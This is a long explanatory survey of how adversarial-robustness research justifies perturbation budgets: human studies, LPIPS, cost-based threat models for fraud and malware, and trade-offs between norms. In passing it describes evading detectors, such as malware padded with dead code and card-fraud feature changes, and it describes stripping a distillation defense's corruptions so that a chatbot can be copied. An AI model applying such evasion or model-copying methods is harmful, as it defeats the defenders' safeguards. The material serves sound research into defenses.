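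People notice less when they can't compare an image with its original. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered images in random order. They flagged 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

A second test in the same paper shows that perturbations with the same budget can differ widely in visibility. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and only about 30% from each of the other two. A smaller study in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) found a similar spread. Its eight participants mistook between 11.5% and 57% of the altered images for originals, depending on the attack.

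Researchers no longer agree that 8/255 is a small change. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people that used an image with a budget of 8/255 as its introductory example of a "highly perturbed" image.

### A separate budget for each input or class

Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a different threshold for each image, which can restore validity for inputs close to another class without shrinking the ball for the rest. A single budget is limited by the closest pair of images with different labels. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in L2 distance. Moving each image half that distance toward the other makes them identical, so a single L2 budget for the whole dataset has to stay below about 1.6.

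A budget for each class is easier to set. A researcher could give 4s, 7s and 9s smaller budgets because they resemble each other. This assumes that the members of a class are about equally far from other classes, but a neatly written 7 may be much further from a 9 than a sloppy 7 is.

Budgets for individual inputs need no such assumption, but they require finding ε*(x) for every x. Finding a label-changing image gives only an upper limit on ε*(x), because there may be a closer one. Sharif and colleagues point out that without a principled automated method, people may have to judge every image. The approach also suits evaluation better than deployment, because a deployed model receives only the altered image and can't look up the original's budget. Individual budgets don't improve coverage either, because each set is still an L-p ball that leaves out small shifts and rotations.

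### Learned perceptual distances

Another repair replaces the norm with a measure closer to human vision. SSIM was an early candidate, but it can fail both requirements. Sharif and colleagues found pictures of two different animals with an SSIM of 0.89, while one of these pictures and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.77. A slightly rotated and shifted photograph of a horse scored 0.36 against the original.

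Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares how a neural network responds to two images. The network processes each image in layers, and every layer produces a set of numbers called activations. After scaling, these numbers form one long vector φ(x), and the distance between two images is

$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

S(x) then consists of all images within some LPIPS distance of x. This is still an L2 ball, but in the space of activations. Shifting an image slightly can change nearly every pixel but have little effect on φ(x), so S(x) can include the shifted image.

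To check the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk photographs paired with versions altered by one of seven attacks at one of three strengths. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image for a second, and said whether the two images were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When shown identical pairs, participants called only 4.1% of them different.

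The average LPIPS distance of an attack's images correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with the share of pairs that people called different. The researchers calculated LPIPS with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which matched people's answers better than the other networks they tried. However, the correlation is between averages over groups of images, so LPIPS may still be a poor predictor of people's answers for a single image.

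They then trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks within an LPIPS ball. One variant measured distance with a separate AlexNet, and the other used the network being trained. The last column gives the share of images that a network classified correctly under all four test attacks: L-infinity, L2, displaced pixels and changed colors.

| Training | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | Displaced pixels | All four attacks |
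|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L-infinity attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Against the worst of the four attacks for each image | 84.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% | 21.4% |
| LPIPS, measured by the network itself | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.9% |
| LPIPS, measured by AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% |

Training with LPIPS improved coverage considerably, even though it included none of the four attacks. It also lowered accuracy, both on unaltered images and under the L-infinity attack. Even the best network kept an accuracy of only 9.8% under the strongest attack within the LPIPS ball.

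The new assumption is that the measuring network's distances match human judgments of similarity, even for images that an attacker has searched for. This is a strong assumption, because adversarial examples are inputs on which neural networks and people disagree. An attacker might find an image that is close to the original in LPIPS but looks different to people. S(x) also depends on which network measures the distance, and if that is the network being trained, S(x) changes during training.

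A low LPIPS value also doesn't prove a change is invisible, as *RAID* (2025), a test collection for detectors of AI-generated images, warns. Its altered images have average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at budgets of 8, 16 and 32/255. Comparisons with everyday edits make such numbers easier to interpret. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), changes within 8/255 have an average LPIPS distance of 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the image, and 0.006 for saving it again as a high-quality JPEG. The paper calls the attack's changes small but explicitly doesn't claim they are invisible.

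### Distances built for a task

Researchers can also list the changes that leave the label unchanged in a particular task and build S(x) from them. Jordan and colleagues combine several kinds of change in sequence, each with its own limit. For CIFAR-10 they allow noise of up to 8/255, rotations of up to 7.5 degrees, shifts of up to 3.2 pixels, and small displacements of individual pixels. They prove that for nearly all real images, noise and displacement together can produce images that neither can produce alone.

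Such a set covers only the changes its designers thought of. Anyone who uses it assumes that their list is complete enough for the claim and that every combination of allowed changes keeps the label. Whether a change keeps the label depends on the task. For example, turning an image upside down keeps the label of a dog but changes a 6 into a 9.

Sharif and colleagues explain that combining several distances doesn't automatically solve the problem. If S(x) contains every image that is close by at least one measure, it includes every label-changing image that any one measure allows. If S(x) contains only images that are close by all the measures, it leaves out every image that any one measure excludes.

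A perfect distance would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because a classifier could then store one labeled example per class and give each new image the label of the closest example. Mangal and colleagues hold that semantic similarity can't be formalized at all. In practice, then, people have to check any distance, including an L-p norm, against their own judgment.

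### A procedure for setting ε

Sharif and colleagues recommend that researchers run studies with human participants and not rely on similarity measures alone. The experiments above suggest how to do this for an L-p budget:

1. Decide in advance when a label counts as changed and what share of changed labels is tolerable. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% of raters to agree on a new label. It makes sense to count images that people can no longer recognize separately.
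2. Measure the distance from each test input to the nearest one with a different label. Half of this distance is an upper limit for ε, and the smallest distances matter more than the median. This step can only rule budgets out. The 7 and the 9 in Goodfellow's example have an L-infinity distance of 0.996, which gives a limit of about 0.5, but people already read some digits differently at 0.3.
3. Alter a random sample of inputs at rising budgets, for example 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. Use attacks on robust networks as well as deliberate attempts to change what people see, both by program and by hand. Random noise is too weak a test because it rarely resembles another object.
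4. Ask people who haven't seen the originals to label the results, and allow them to answer that they can't tell. Mix in unaltered images to find out how often people err without any attack.
5. Set ε to the largest budget up to which the share of changed labels stays within the tolerance. The sample has to be big enough for this. If none of 100 labels changes, the true share could still be about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A limit of 1% takes about 300 images without a single change.
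6. Report the model's accuracy at every budget, not only at ε, and plot people's accuracy on the same images next to it. Where people's answers begin to change, a higher score for the model no longer clearly means better performance.

The human study in this procedure is an attack with people as the target. If it finds label changes, the budget is too large. If it finds none, a more skillful attack might still succeed, so ε may be too high but is unlikely to be too low. The study also tests only the validity of perturbations inside the ball. Shifts, rotations and other changes outside it need their own limits, which researchers can set in the same way.

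Neither of the two customary L-infinity budgets meets a 1% tolerance. On MNIST, people changed their answer for 21% to 26% of the digits at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, about 7% of the test images were invalid at 8/255. Some of these were hard to recognize before the attack, but the raters' accuracy dropped far too much for that to explain most of them.

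## Justifying the bound by what an attacker can do

If a defense is meant to provide security, its L-p bound has to describe a limit on some actual attacker. An attacker who can succeed with an obvious change has no reason to stay inside the ball, even if every change inside it leaves a horse looking like a horse. S(x) should contain every input that the attacker is able and willing to make and submit.

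Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the usual L-p bound does badly by this standard. They surveyed defense papers that cite security as their motive and found that well over fifty shared the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may add any perturbation whose L-p norm is at most ε. They then looked for attacks on real products and services that would fit these rules.

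### Five kinds of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can choose their starting input and by what must remain true of the input they submit.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
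| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Entering a guarded area in disguise, past cameras that look for banned people |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Sending spam that delivers an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

The pirate has to show that particular boxing match, so he can't choose his starting point. But his viewers want to watch it, so they will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen, and pirates already use such tricks.

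The guards in the disguise scenario don't know what the banned people look like and only watch for suspicious behavior. They have no original face to compare with, so the size of the change doesn't matter. Spammers often compose their images from scratch, so there is no starting image.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which an attacker needs the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original. A less noticeable change often helps the attacker, since it may take longer to detect or be easier to deny. But if an invisible change doesn't work, he can make a visible one or start from a different input. Only five researchers took part in this 2018 search, and they call their scenarios sketches, so a real case may exist. People who alter their own photographs to stop image generators from copying their faces come close. Even for them, a faintly visible change makes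 the photograph less attractive but doesn't make the protection fail.

A small L-p ball resembles only the indistinguishable kind, and even there L-p distance is a poor proxy for what people perceive. For the other four kinds, the ball leaves out most of what the attacker can do.

### Cheaper ways to cause the same error

Defense papers often mention an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over, put a bag over it, or cover it with a picture of another sign. None of this takes any knowledge of machine learning, and a fallen sign fools the classifier in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

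They apply the same test to license plates. A driver might print a subtle pattern on his plate to make traffic cameras misread it, but people may review the photographs, and they could still read the number. A spray that overexposes the photograph, or fake mud, keeps both the camera and the reviewer from reading it.

This test concerns an attacker's incentives, so it doesn't show that a subtle attack would fail. Somebody will report a fallen stop sign, while a subtly altered one might stay up for months. A defender who takes such attacks seriously can include them in the threat model, but must then explain why the attacker's need for secrecy corresponds to the chosen norm and budget.

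Gilmer and colleagues also describe the test set attack, in which an attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defense they surveyed is vulnerable because each makes some errors on ordinary test data. If the errors are independent and occur at rate e, the attacker needs 1/e attempts on average. The CIFAR-10 network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks gets 13.2% of unaltered images wrong, so the attacker would need fewer than eight attempts on average, compared with twenty for a network with a 5% error rate.

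Many defenses raise the error rate on unaltered inputs, which makes them easier to beat in this way than an undefended model. The paper concludes that one should assume a higher test error makes a system less secure. But this holds only when the attacker can choose among inputs. The pirate has only one boxing match, and if the filter recognizes the unmodified version, he has to alter it.

### Goodfellow's dissent

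Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees on this point in a subsection of his own. He argues that an ordinary test set doesn't necessarily resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, and that the volume of input space on which a model errs is mostly irrelevant. For security, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and occur across many models. The one-step attack from his 2014 paper produces a set of inputs with zero volume, yet for most undefended models that set very probably contains an error.

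He would therefore weigh accuracy with and without an attacker by how often an attacker is present. If a share q of all inputs comes from attackers, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{attacked}}.$$

Suppose a defense lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs by 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by 45 points. It breaks even when q, the share of inputs that come from attackers, is 5/(5 + 45), or 10%. In a comparison that Goodfellow cites, which used a ten-step L-infinity attack, a defended model is more accurate overall than the undefended one once attackers send more than 7.1% of the inputs. The measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the true break-even share may be higher.

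Goodfellow's calculation is a sensible way to decide whether a defense is worth the loss of ordinary accuracy, but it makes the choice of perturbation set more important. If most attackers would knock over a stop sign or submit unmodified inputs, the relevant q is only the share of inputs from attackers who stay inside the ball. For a defense against tiny changes to the sign, that share may be close to zero.

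### A robust MNIST network outside its ball

Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and none had succeeded. The test represents an attacker who wants to post compromising pictures of someone on social media despite an automatic filter. The pictures must still clearly show the victim, so the altered MNIST images had to clearly show the original digit.

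The researchers counted a pixel as foreground if it was within two horizontal or vertical steps of a pixel brighter than 0.7. Everything else was background, which their attack could change by any amount. The attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

They also drew a line across each digit in a random direction and kept trying new lines until the network made an error. This took a median of six queries and required no knowledge of the network's weights, design or training data.

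Both attacks go beyond the budget of 0.3, but a bigger ball wouldn't help. The background changes were so large in every L-p norm that a ball containing them would also contain images of other digits.

A defender could probably handle random lines by training on them, but the attacker could then use circles. Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggest testing defenses on whole families of content-preserving changes that were excluded from training. They also point out that a website might ban a user at the first prohibited upload. Six attempts would then be too many, so the threat model should specify the number of attempts as well as the permitted changes.

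### Deriving a bound from costs

When an attacker has to pay for each change, a budget in money can replace ε. Suppose an online marketplace uses a linear model to detect fake seller accounts. A fraudster can buy reviews, an older account or product photographs. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Feature | Cost per unit | Effect on fraud score per unit | Effect per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
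| Reviews | $2 | −0.03 | −0.015 |
| Account age in months | $5 | −0.10 | −0.020 |
| Photographs | $0.50 | −0.004 | −0.008 |

If δᵢ is the change in feature i, cᵢ its cost per unit and B the fraudster's budget, the perturbation set contains all accounts that he can reach with

$$\sum_i c_i|\delta_i| \le B.$$

With $20, the attacker can buy ten reviews, four months of account age, forty photographs, or a mix, such as five reviews and two months of account age.

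Against a linear model, he does best by spending everything on the feature with the largest effect per dollar. If wᵢ is the effect of one unit of feature i, he can lower the score by at most

$$B\,\max_i \frac{|w_i|}{c_i} = 20 \times 0.02 = 0.40.$$

Suppose the marketplace blocks accounts with a score of 0.5 or more. A fraudster with $20 can lower an account's score from 0.85 to 0.45 and avoid the block, but an account that starts at 0.9 or higher stays blocked whatever the fraudster buys. That guarantee is a certificate for a budget of $20. People who know the market for fake accounts can judge whether that budget is realistic, which they can't do for an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

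The inequality describes a weighted L1 ball. If we express every feature in dollars by multiplying it by its cost, it becomes an ordinary L1 ball with a radius of $20. The attacker's actual options fill the whole ball only under several conditions:

- **The costs add up.** There are no discounts for buying several things together, and no single purchase changes two features.
- **Each cost is proportional to the size of the change.** If a forged document costs the same whatever is written on it, the budget limits the number of forgeries and not their size.
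- **Raising a feature costs the same as lowering it.** Otherwise the ball is lopsided.
- **Every feature has a positive, finite price.** The attacker can change a free feature without limit and can't change one that is not for sale.
- **Features can take any value.** Reviews come in whole numbers and can't be negative, so the fraudster can reach only some points in the ball.

Using a different norm would distort the budget. The smallest box that contains every $20 purchase also allows ten reviews, four months of account age and forty photographs at once, which would cost $60. An unweighted L1 ball needs a radius of 40 to include the forty photographs, so it also includes forty months of account age, which would cost $200.

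### Prices for fraud

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) develop this approach in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. Tabular data are records with named columns, such as a transaction's amount and the type of device that sent it. A change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, can be judged by what it costs the attacker, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is imperceptible.

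One of their datasets contains about 600,000 card transactions, some of them fraudulent. They assume a fraudster can change three features: the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20, roughly the price on darknet markets at the time. Their attack succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of $10 and 57% with $30, averaged over three kinds of model.

These costs are rough guesses, but the perturbation set doesn't depend much on them. Any budget from $0.30 to just under $20 buys the same changes, a new device type and a new email domain, so the defender mainly needs to know whether the fraudster will pay for another card.

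The budget can also depend on what the attacker stands to gain. If g(x) is the gain from a successful attack and τ is the smallest profit that he will accept, he can spend up to

$$\varepsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau.$$

A fraudster who only wants to break even will buy a $20 card for a $2,000 transaction but not for a $15 one. Unlike a separate threshold for each image, a budget based on the attacker's gain also works in deployment, because the defender can read the gain from the transaction, as long as the attacker can't change the amount.

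A defender who is unsure of the attacker's costs should underestimate rather than overestimate them, because lower costs make the perturbation set larger, and a model that is robust on the larger set is also robust against an attacker with higher costs. Underestimating the attacker's budget can be expensive, though. When Kireev and colleagues trained a model for a budget of 10, an attacker with a budget of 1,000 made a high profit. They say the main limitation of their method is that the defender must estimate the attacker's costs, budget and gains.

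An overly cautious estimate of what an attacker can do makes a model less accurate. A model that ignores every feature an attacker can change is immune to those changes, so a defense is only worth using if it is more accurate than that model. Ignoring the features lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on the card transactions and from 68.0% to 55.6% on a set of loan applications. On a dataset for detecting Twitter bots, it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the researchers didn't test other defenses there. On the card transactions, training for a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the three features was better.

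Changing the scale can make some costs proportional to the change when they weren't before. The loan data include credit scores between 0 and 1, which an applicant can raise by paying somebody with excellent credit to share an account. In the researchers' model, each such deal halves the distance to a perfect score, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. Replacing the score s with the logarithm of 1 − s makes equal steps cost the same, and the weighted L1 ball applies again.

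Kireev and colleagues require only that the attacker can make and afford the change, not that the correct label stays the same. This makes no difference for card fraud, because a fraudulent payment is still fraudulent when it comes from another phone. It can matter for loans, because a forged diploma doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay but a real one might, and a model that ignored a real one would then be wrong. A bound justified by what the attacker can do therefore still needs a check that the attacker's changes don't make the model's new answer correct.

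### Records that can't exist

An attacker also can't submit an impossible record. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied an attack designed for images to tabular data. Without further constraints, the attack put values as high as 247,739 into State, a categorical column. A version with added constraints produced values that made sense.

A proof of robustness remains valid if S(x) includes impossible records, since a proof for the larger set also covers the possible records in it. But a successful attack that uses an impossible record doesn't show that a real attacker could succeed, and a defender may sacrifice accuracy to protect against such records.

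*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies for three kinds of constraint. Of these studies, 33 considered which features an attacker can change, and 38 respected structural constraints on the data. Only 13 addressed both of these and the relationships between features.

Relationships between features are the hardest to specify. CaFA, an attack that *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses, infers them from the data as rules about which combinations must not occur. A rule might exclude a twelve-year-old with twenty years of work experience. CaFA first looks for a change within a limit on the attacker's effort. A logic solver then checks the changed record against the rules, and if the record breaks any, CaFA adjusts some features until it complies. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that CaFA's developers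 found it produced more successful attacks that were also possible records than earlier methods did, while changing fewer features.

Inferred rules can be too strict or too loose. A combination may be missing from the data only because it is rare, and an attacker could still submit it. A proof that relies on a rule excluding that combination would leave out a real attack.

### Programs that must still run

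Malware adds another difficulty, because the attacker changes a program but the classifier sees only a list of its features, such as the permissions it asks for. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out four things that a threat model of this kind should specify:

- which edits the attacker can make
- what the program must still do afterwards
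- how it can look plausible to a human analyst
- which automatic cleaning steps, such as the removal of unused code, the changes have to survive

These requirements also limit how an attacker can change the feature list. An attacker who only adds code can add features but can't remove them. Each feature then has its own lower and upper limit, so the resulting set is a lopsided box rather than an L-infinity ball centered on the original program.

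Some malware defenses assume the attacker changes only a small number of features, which is an L0 bound. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would respect such a limit. Edits to a program also have side effects. To add one function call, the attacker may have to add its parameters and import other code, and each addition can change further features. So the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

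Pierazzi and colleagues demonstrated this by taking code from harmless apps and adding it to Android malware, where it never runs. The altered malware evaded both a well-known classifier and a hardened version of it designed to force attackers to change more features.

They also prove that an attack with a real program can exist only if an attack on the feature list exists within the same constraints. A certificate for all permitted feature lists therefore covers all permitted programs, provided that the constraints don't exclude anything the attacker can achieve. An attack on the feature list doesn't guarantee an attack with a real program, because there may be no working program with those features. This problem hardly arises with digital images, because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

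### When an L-p bound follows from the setting

In some settings the attacker's limits do have the shape of an L-p ball:

| Limit on the attacker | Resulting bound |
|---|---|
| He can change any k features, each as much as he likes | L0 size of at most k |
| He pays for each unit of change from a fixed budget | Weighted L1 |
| He can add a signal with limited total energy | L2 |
| Each value has to stay within a fixed tolerance | L-infinity, or a box if the tolerances differ |

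An L0 bound suits an attacker who can make any two of ten sensors report whatever he wants. It also suits one who pays a fixed price per falsified entry, since at $5 each, a $20 budget buys any four. Gilmer and colleagues credit an early paper on spam detection with a realistic justification for its L0 bound. But the attacker must be able to choose which features to change. The card fraudster can edit only three particular columns, so his set of possible changes is much smaller than an L0 ball of size 3.

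A check on sensor readings can justify an L-infinity bound. Suppose a factory compares each thermometer with a trusted second one and rejects the reading if they differ by more than 0.5 degrees. If the trusted thermometers can be wrong by up to 0.1 degrees, an attacker who controls all the others can move each reading at most 0.6 degrees from the true temperature without being rejected. This gives ε = 0.6, a value based on the equipment rather than on earlier papers. If the factory checks only the average difference, the attacker can move one reading much further, and the L-infinity bound no longer holds.

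Several limits can apply at once. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) defines a perturbation set for images by a limit on the average change, a separate cap on each pixel value, and the valid range of brightness. The resulting set is the part of an L1 ball that lies inside a box. The same shape would describe the marketplace fraudster's options if he had $20 but sellers offered only six reviews.

None of these limits applies to an attacker who uploads a digital photograph. He can freely change every pixel by any amount, as long as he keeps some content in the picture. An L-p bound on images is therefore hard to justify by what an attacker can do, although most research on L-p bounds uses images.

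### Realistic budgets in recent work

Some papers have adopted cost-based threat models. *Boundary on the Table* (2025), which proposes an attack on tabular data, describes the attacker's options in terms of his costs, his gains and the features he can't change. But many papers still take their budgets from earlier work. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes features that a customer can manipulate, such as repayment amounts, from fixed ones, such as the date of birth, but it uses an L-infinity budget of 0.05 because earlier papers on tabular data did. The list of editable features reflects what a fraudster can do, but a single budget for all of them doesn't account for some changes costing him much more than others.

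The same problem arises when the attacker doesn't alter inputs. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who copy a chatbot by training their own model on its answers. The paper proposes separate budgets for the number of queries and the number of distinct prompts. The attacker's money and the provider's usage limits restrict the queries, and good prompts are expensive to write. Anything the attacker does on his own computers counts against neither budget.

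They applied this to a defense that slightly corrupts a chatbot's answers to make them less useful for training. The corrupted answers often contained repetitive passages. Deleting these passages took no additional queries and made the copied model significantly more accurate than the defense's original evaluation had reported. That evaluation had assumed that the attacker trains on the answers unedited, although he could edit them first.

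## Using an L-p ball as a test problem

Some researchers treat robustness inside an L-p ball as a test problem, without claiming that the ball matches what people see or what attackers do. Carlini and colleagues defend this as "a useful exercise".

The defense makes three claims:

- An L-p ball is precise enough for an experiment to refute a claim of robustness.
- A model that fails inside the ball will also fail against real attackers.
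- Methods that researchers develop for the ball may help against other changes too.

### Claims that an experiment can refute

A claim of 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 is false if an attack within that budget makes the model misclassify more than 40% of the test images. Researchers have refuted many claims this way. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 defenses that later papers showed to be weaker than reported.

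A shared set also makes results comparable. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public benchmark that tests models with AutoAttack and excludes defenses with random outputs. They also invite attacks designed for a particular defense, especially where AutoAttack seems to overestimate its robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured accuracy rose from 46% for Mądry and colleagues' network in 2017 to 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network in 2024. Attacks became stronger over that period, so lenient testing is unlikely to explain the gain. Even so, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe robustness to L-p changes as largely unsolved.

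Other sets of perturbations are defined just as precisely as an L-p ball. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. They test a model by trying the small rotations and shifts one by one. Nobody can do this for an L-p ball. Computing a neural network's exact robustness within the ball is NP-hard, so no known method handles large networks in reasonable time. Gilmer and colleagues partly blame this difficulty for the long series of defenses that looked robust until someone found a better attack.

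So precision is a reason to choose an exactly defined set, but not necessarily an L-p ball. L-p balls do have technical advantages. An attack can follow the gradient of the loss and return to the ball after each step, and many proof methods work with norms.

### When failure inside the ball means failure against real attackers

Carlini and colleagues admit that robustness inside the ball doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they consider it "almost certainly the case" that a lack of robustness inside the ball "will imply lack of robustness in more realistic threat models".

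This inference is valid if the attacker's realistic set S(x) contains the whole ball B(x) around each input. The maximum over a larger set can't be smaller:

$$B(x) \subseteq S(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f(x'),y\big) \;\ge\; \max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(f(x'),y\big).$$

The condition holds for an attacker who uploads a digital photograph, as long as the perturbation budget is small enough to preserve the picture's content. A model that fails inside the ball will then fail against this attacker.

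The inference fails when the ball contains inputs that no attacker can submit. Suppose a detector of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) relies on a single feature, whether a program encrypts files. Switching this feature off is an L0 change of size 1 that makes the detector miss every sample, so its robust accuracy in that ball is 0%. But a program must encrypt files to be ransomware. If attackers cannot hide the encryption from the detector, it may catch all of their ransomware.

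A similar problem is that an attacker needs complete control over the input to reach every point in the ball, as Mangal and colleagues note. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't have that control, because he can't set the pixels that the car's camera records.

When the ball and the realistic set overlap but neither contains the other, researchers can check which adversarial examples a real attacker could submit. If an attack makes a model err on 40 of 100 inputs, and a real attacker could submit 30 of the 40 altered inputs, the model's accuracy against that attacker is at most 70%.

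Even if the realistic set contains the ball, the model that scores better on the ball may score worse on the larger set. Suppose model A has a robust accuracy of 60% on the ball and model B has 40%. On the larger set, A can score at most 60% and B at most 40%, but A could score 5% and B 35%, which would reverse their ranking.

### Goodfellow's hope and the verdict of 2018

Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the L-p ball as a toy problem in their 2014 paper, according to a later paper by Gilmer and colleagues that Goodfellow also co-wrote. Evaluation would be easy, and they hoped the solution would generalize to other problems. The ball let researchers generate many labeled test inputs with little effort, because any image close enough to a labeled one should have the same label.

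The paper concludes that this hadn't worked by 2018. The best solutions essentially trained a network on the same measure later used to evaluate it, and they seemed not to generalize to other threat models. In a footnote, Goodfellow still defends research on small perturbations as basic research that may later matter for security.

"Generalize" can mean here that a network trained for one ball also resists other changes, or that the training method also works for a different set. The evidence for these two claims differs considerably.

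### Robustness in one norm at the expense of another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that on some tasks no network can resist two kinds of change at once. Their task has two classes, labeled +1 and −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals the label with a fixed probability, for example 95%. Each of the d other features is weak, with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

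If d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η is 0.02. A single weak feature carries almost no information about the label. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, or 0.04, can move every weak feature by 0.04, which shifts their sum from around 200 to around −200, but can hardly change x₀. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can turn x₀ from 1 into −1, but can move the sum by only 2. A model that relies on x₀ therefore resists the L-infinity attacker and fails against the L1 attacker, while a model that relies on the sum does the opposite.

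No combination of the features makes a model robust to both attacks. After the L-infinity attack on an input of class +1, the weak features have the same distribution as those of class −1, while x₀ usually still indicates +1. The L1 attack on an input of class −1 produces this same distribution of features. No model can distinguish the two cases from these features, so its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always predicting +1. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly equal lower bound on the error for L-infinity noise combined with rotations and shifts.

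They acknowledge that real data are more complicated than this task, so they also trained networks on CIFAR-10. The budgets were 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255, or about 7.8, for L1. The table gives the union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every listed attack.

| Trained against | L-infinity and L1 attacks | L-infinity attacks, and rotations with shifts |
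|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| L1 only | 53.1% | not tested |
| Rotations and shifts only | not tested | 0.0% |
| Whichever of the two is worse for each image | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Robustness carried over much better from L1 to L-infinity than in the other direction. The network trained only against L1 attacks was 53.4% accurate under L-infinity attacks, compared with 0% for the undefended network. Training against both kinds of attack gave the highest accuracy, 61.1%, but this is still below the 66.2% that would be possible if resisting one attack didn't make it harder to resist the other.

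An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed noise. This reduced the jointly trained network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same kind of mixture reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L-infinity and L1 noise on CIFAR-10 reduced it less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

On MNIST, a network can also learn a solution that depends on the shape of the ball. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of a network trained at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 ignores pixel values below that threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L-infinity attacker can't brighten them enough to affect the network. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold. Gradient-based attacks don't find these perturbations because small increases have no effect on the network.

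The network therefore looked robust to L1 and L2 attacks until Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that don't need the slope. Under these attacks, its accuracy for L2 changes of up to 2 was 11.3%. Networks trained against all three norms learned the same behavior, and their union accuracy was only about 50%.

### Attacks that training did not include

For *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet, each against one of eight attacks. Three attacks add L1, L2 or L-infinity noise. The other five warp the image, alter its JPEG-compressed form, or add fog, snow or a striped texture, with the details chosen to mislead the network.

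They score a network against an attack by adding up its accuracy at six strengths of the attack, dividing by the total for the best networks trained against that attack, and multiplying by 100. A score of 50 means the network is half as accurate as those networks. The last column averages the scores for L1 noise and the five attacks that aren't noise.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | L-infinity score | Mean score on six other attacks |
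|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
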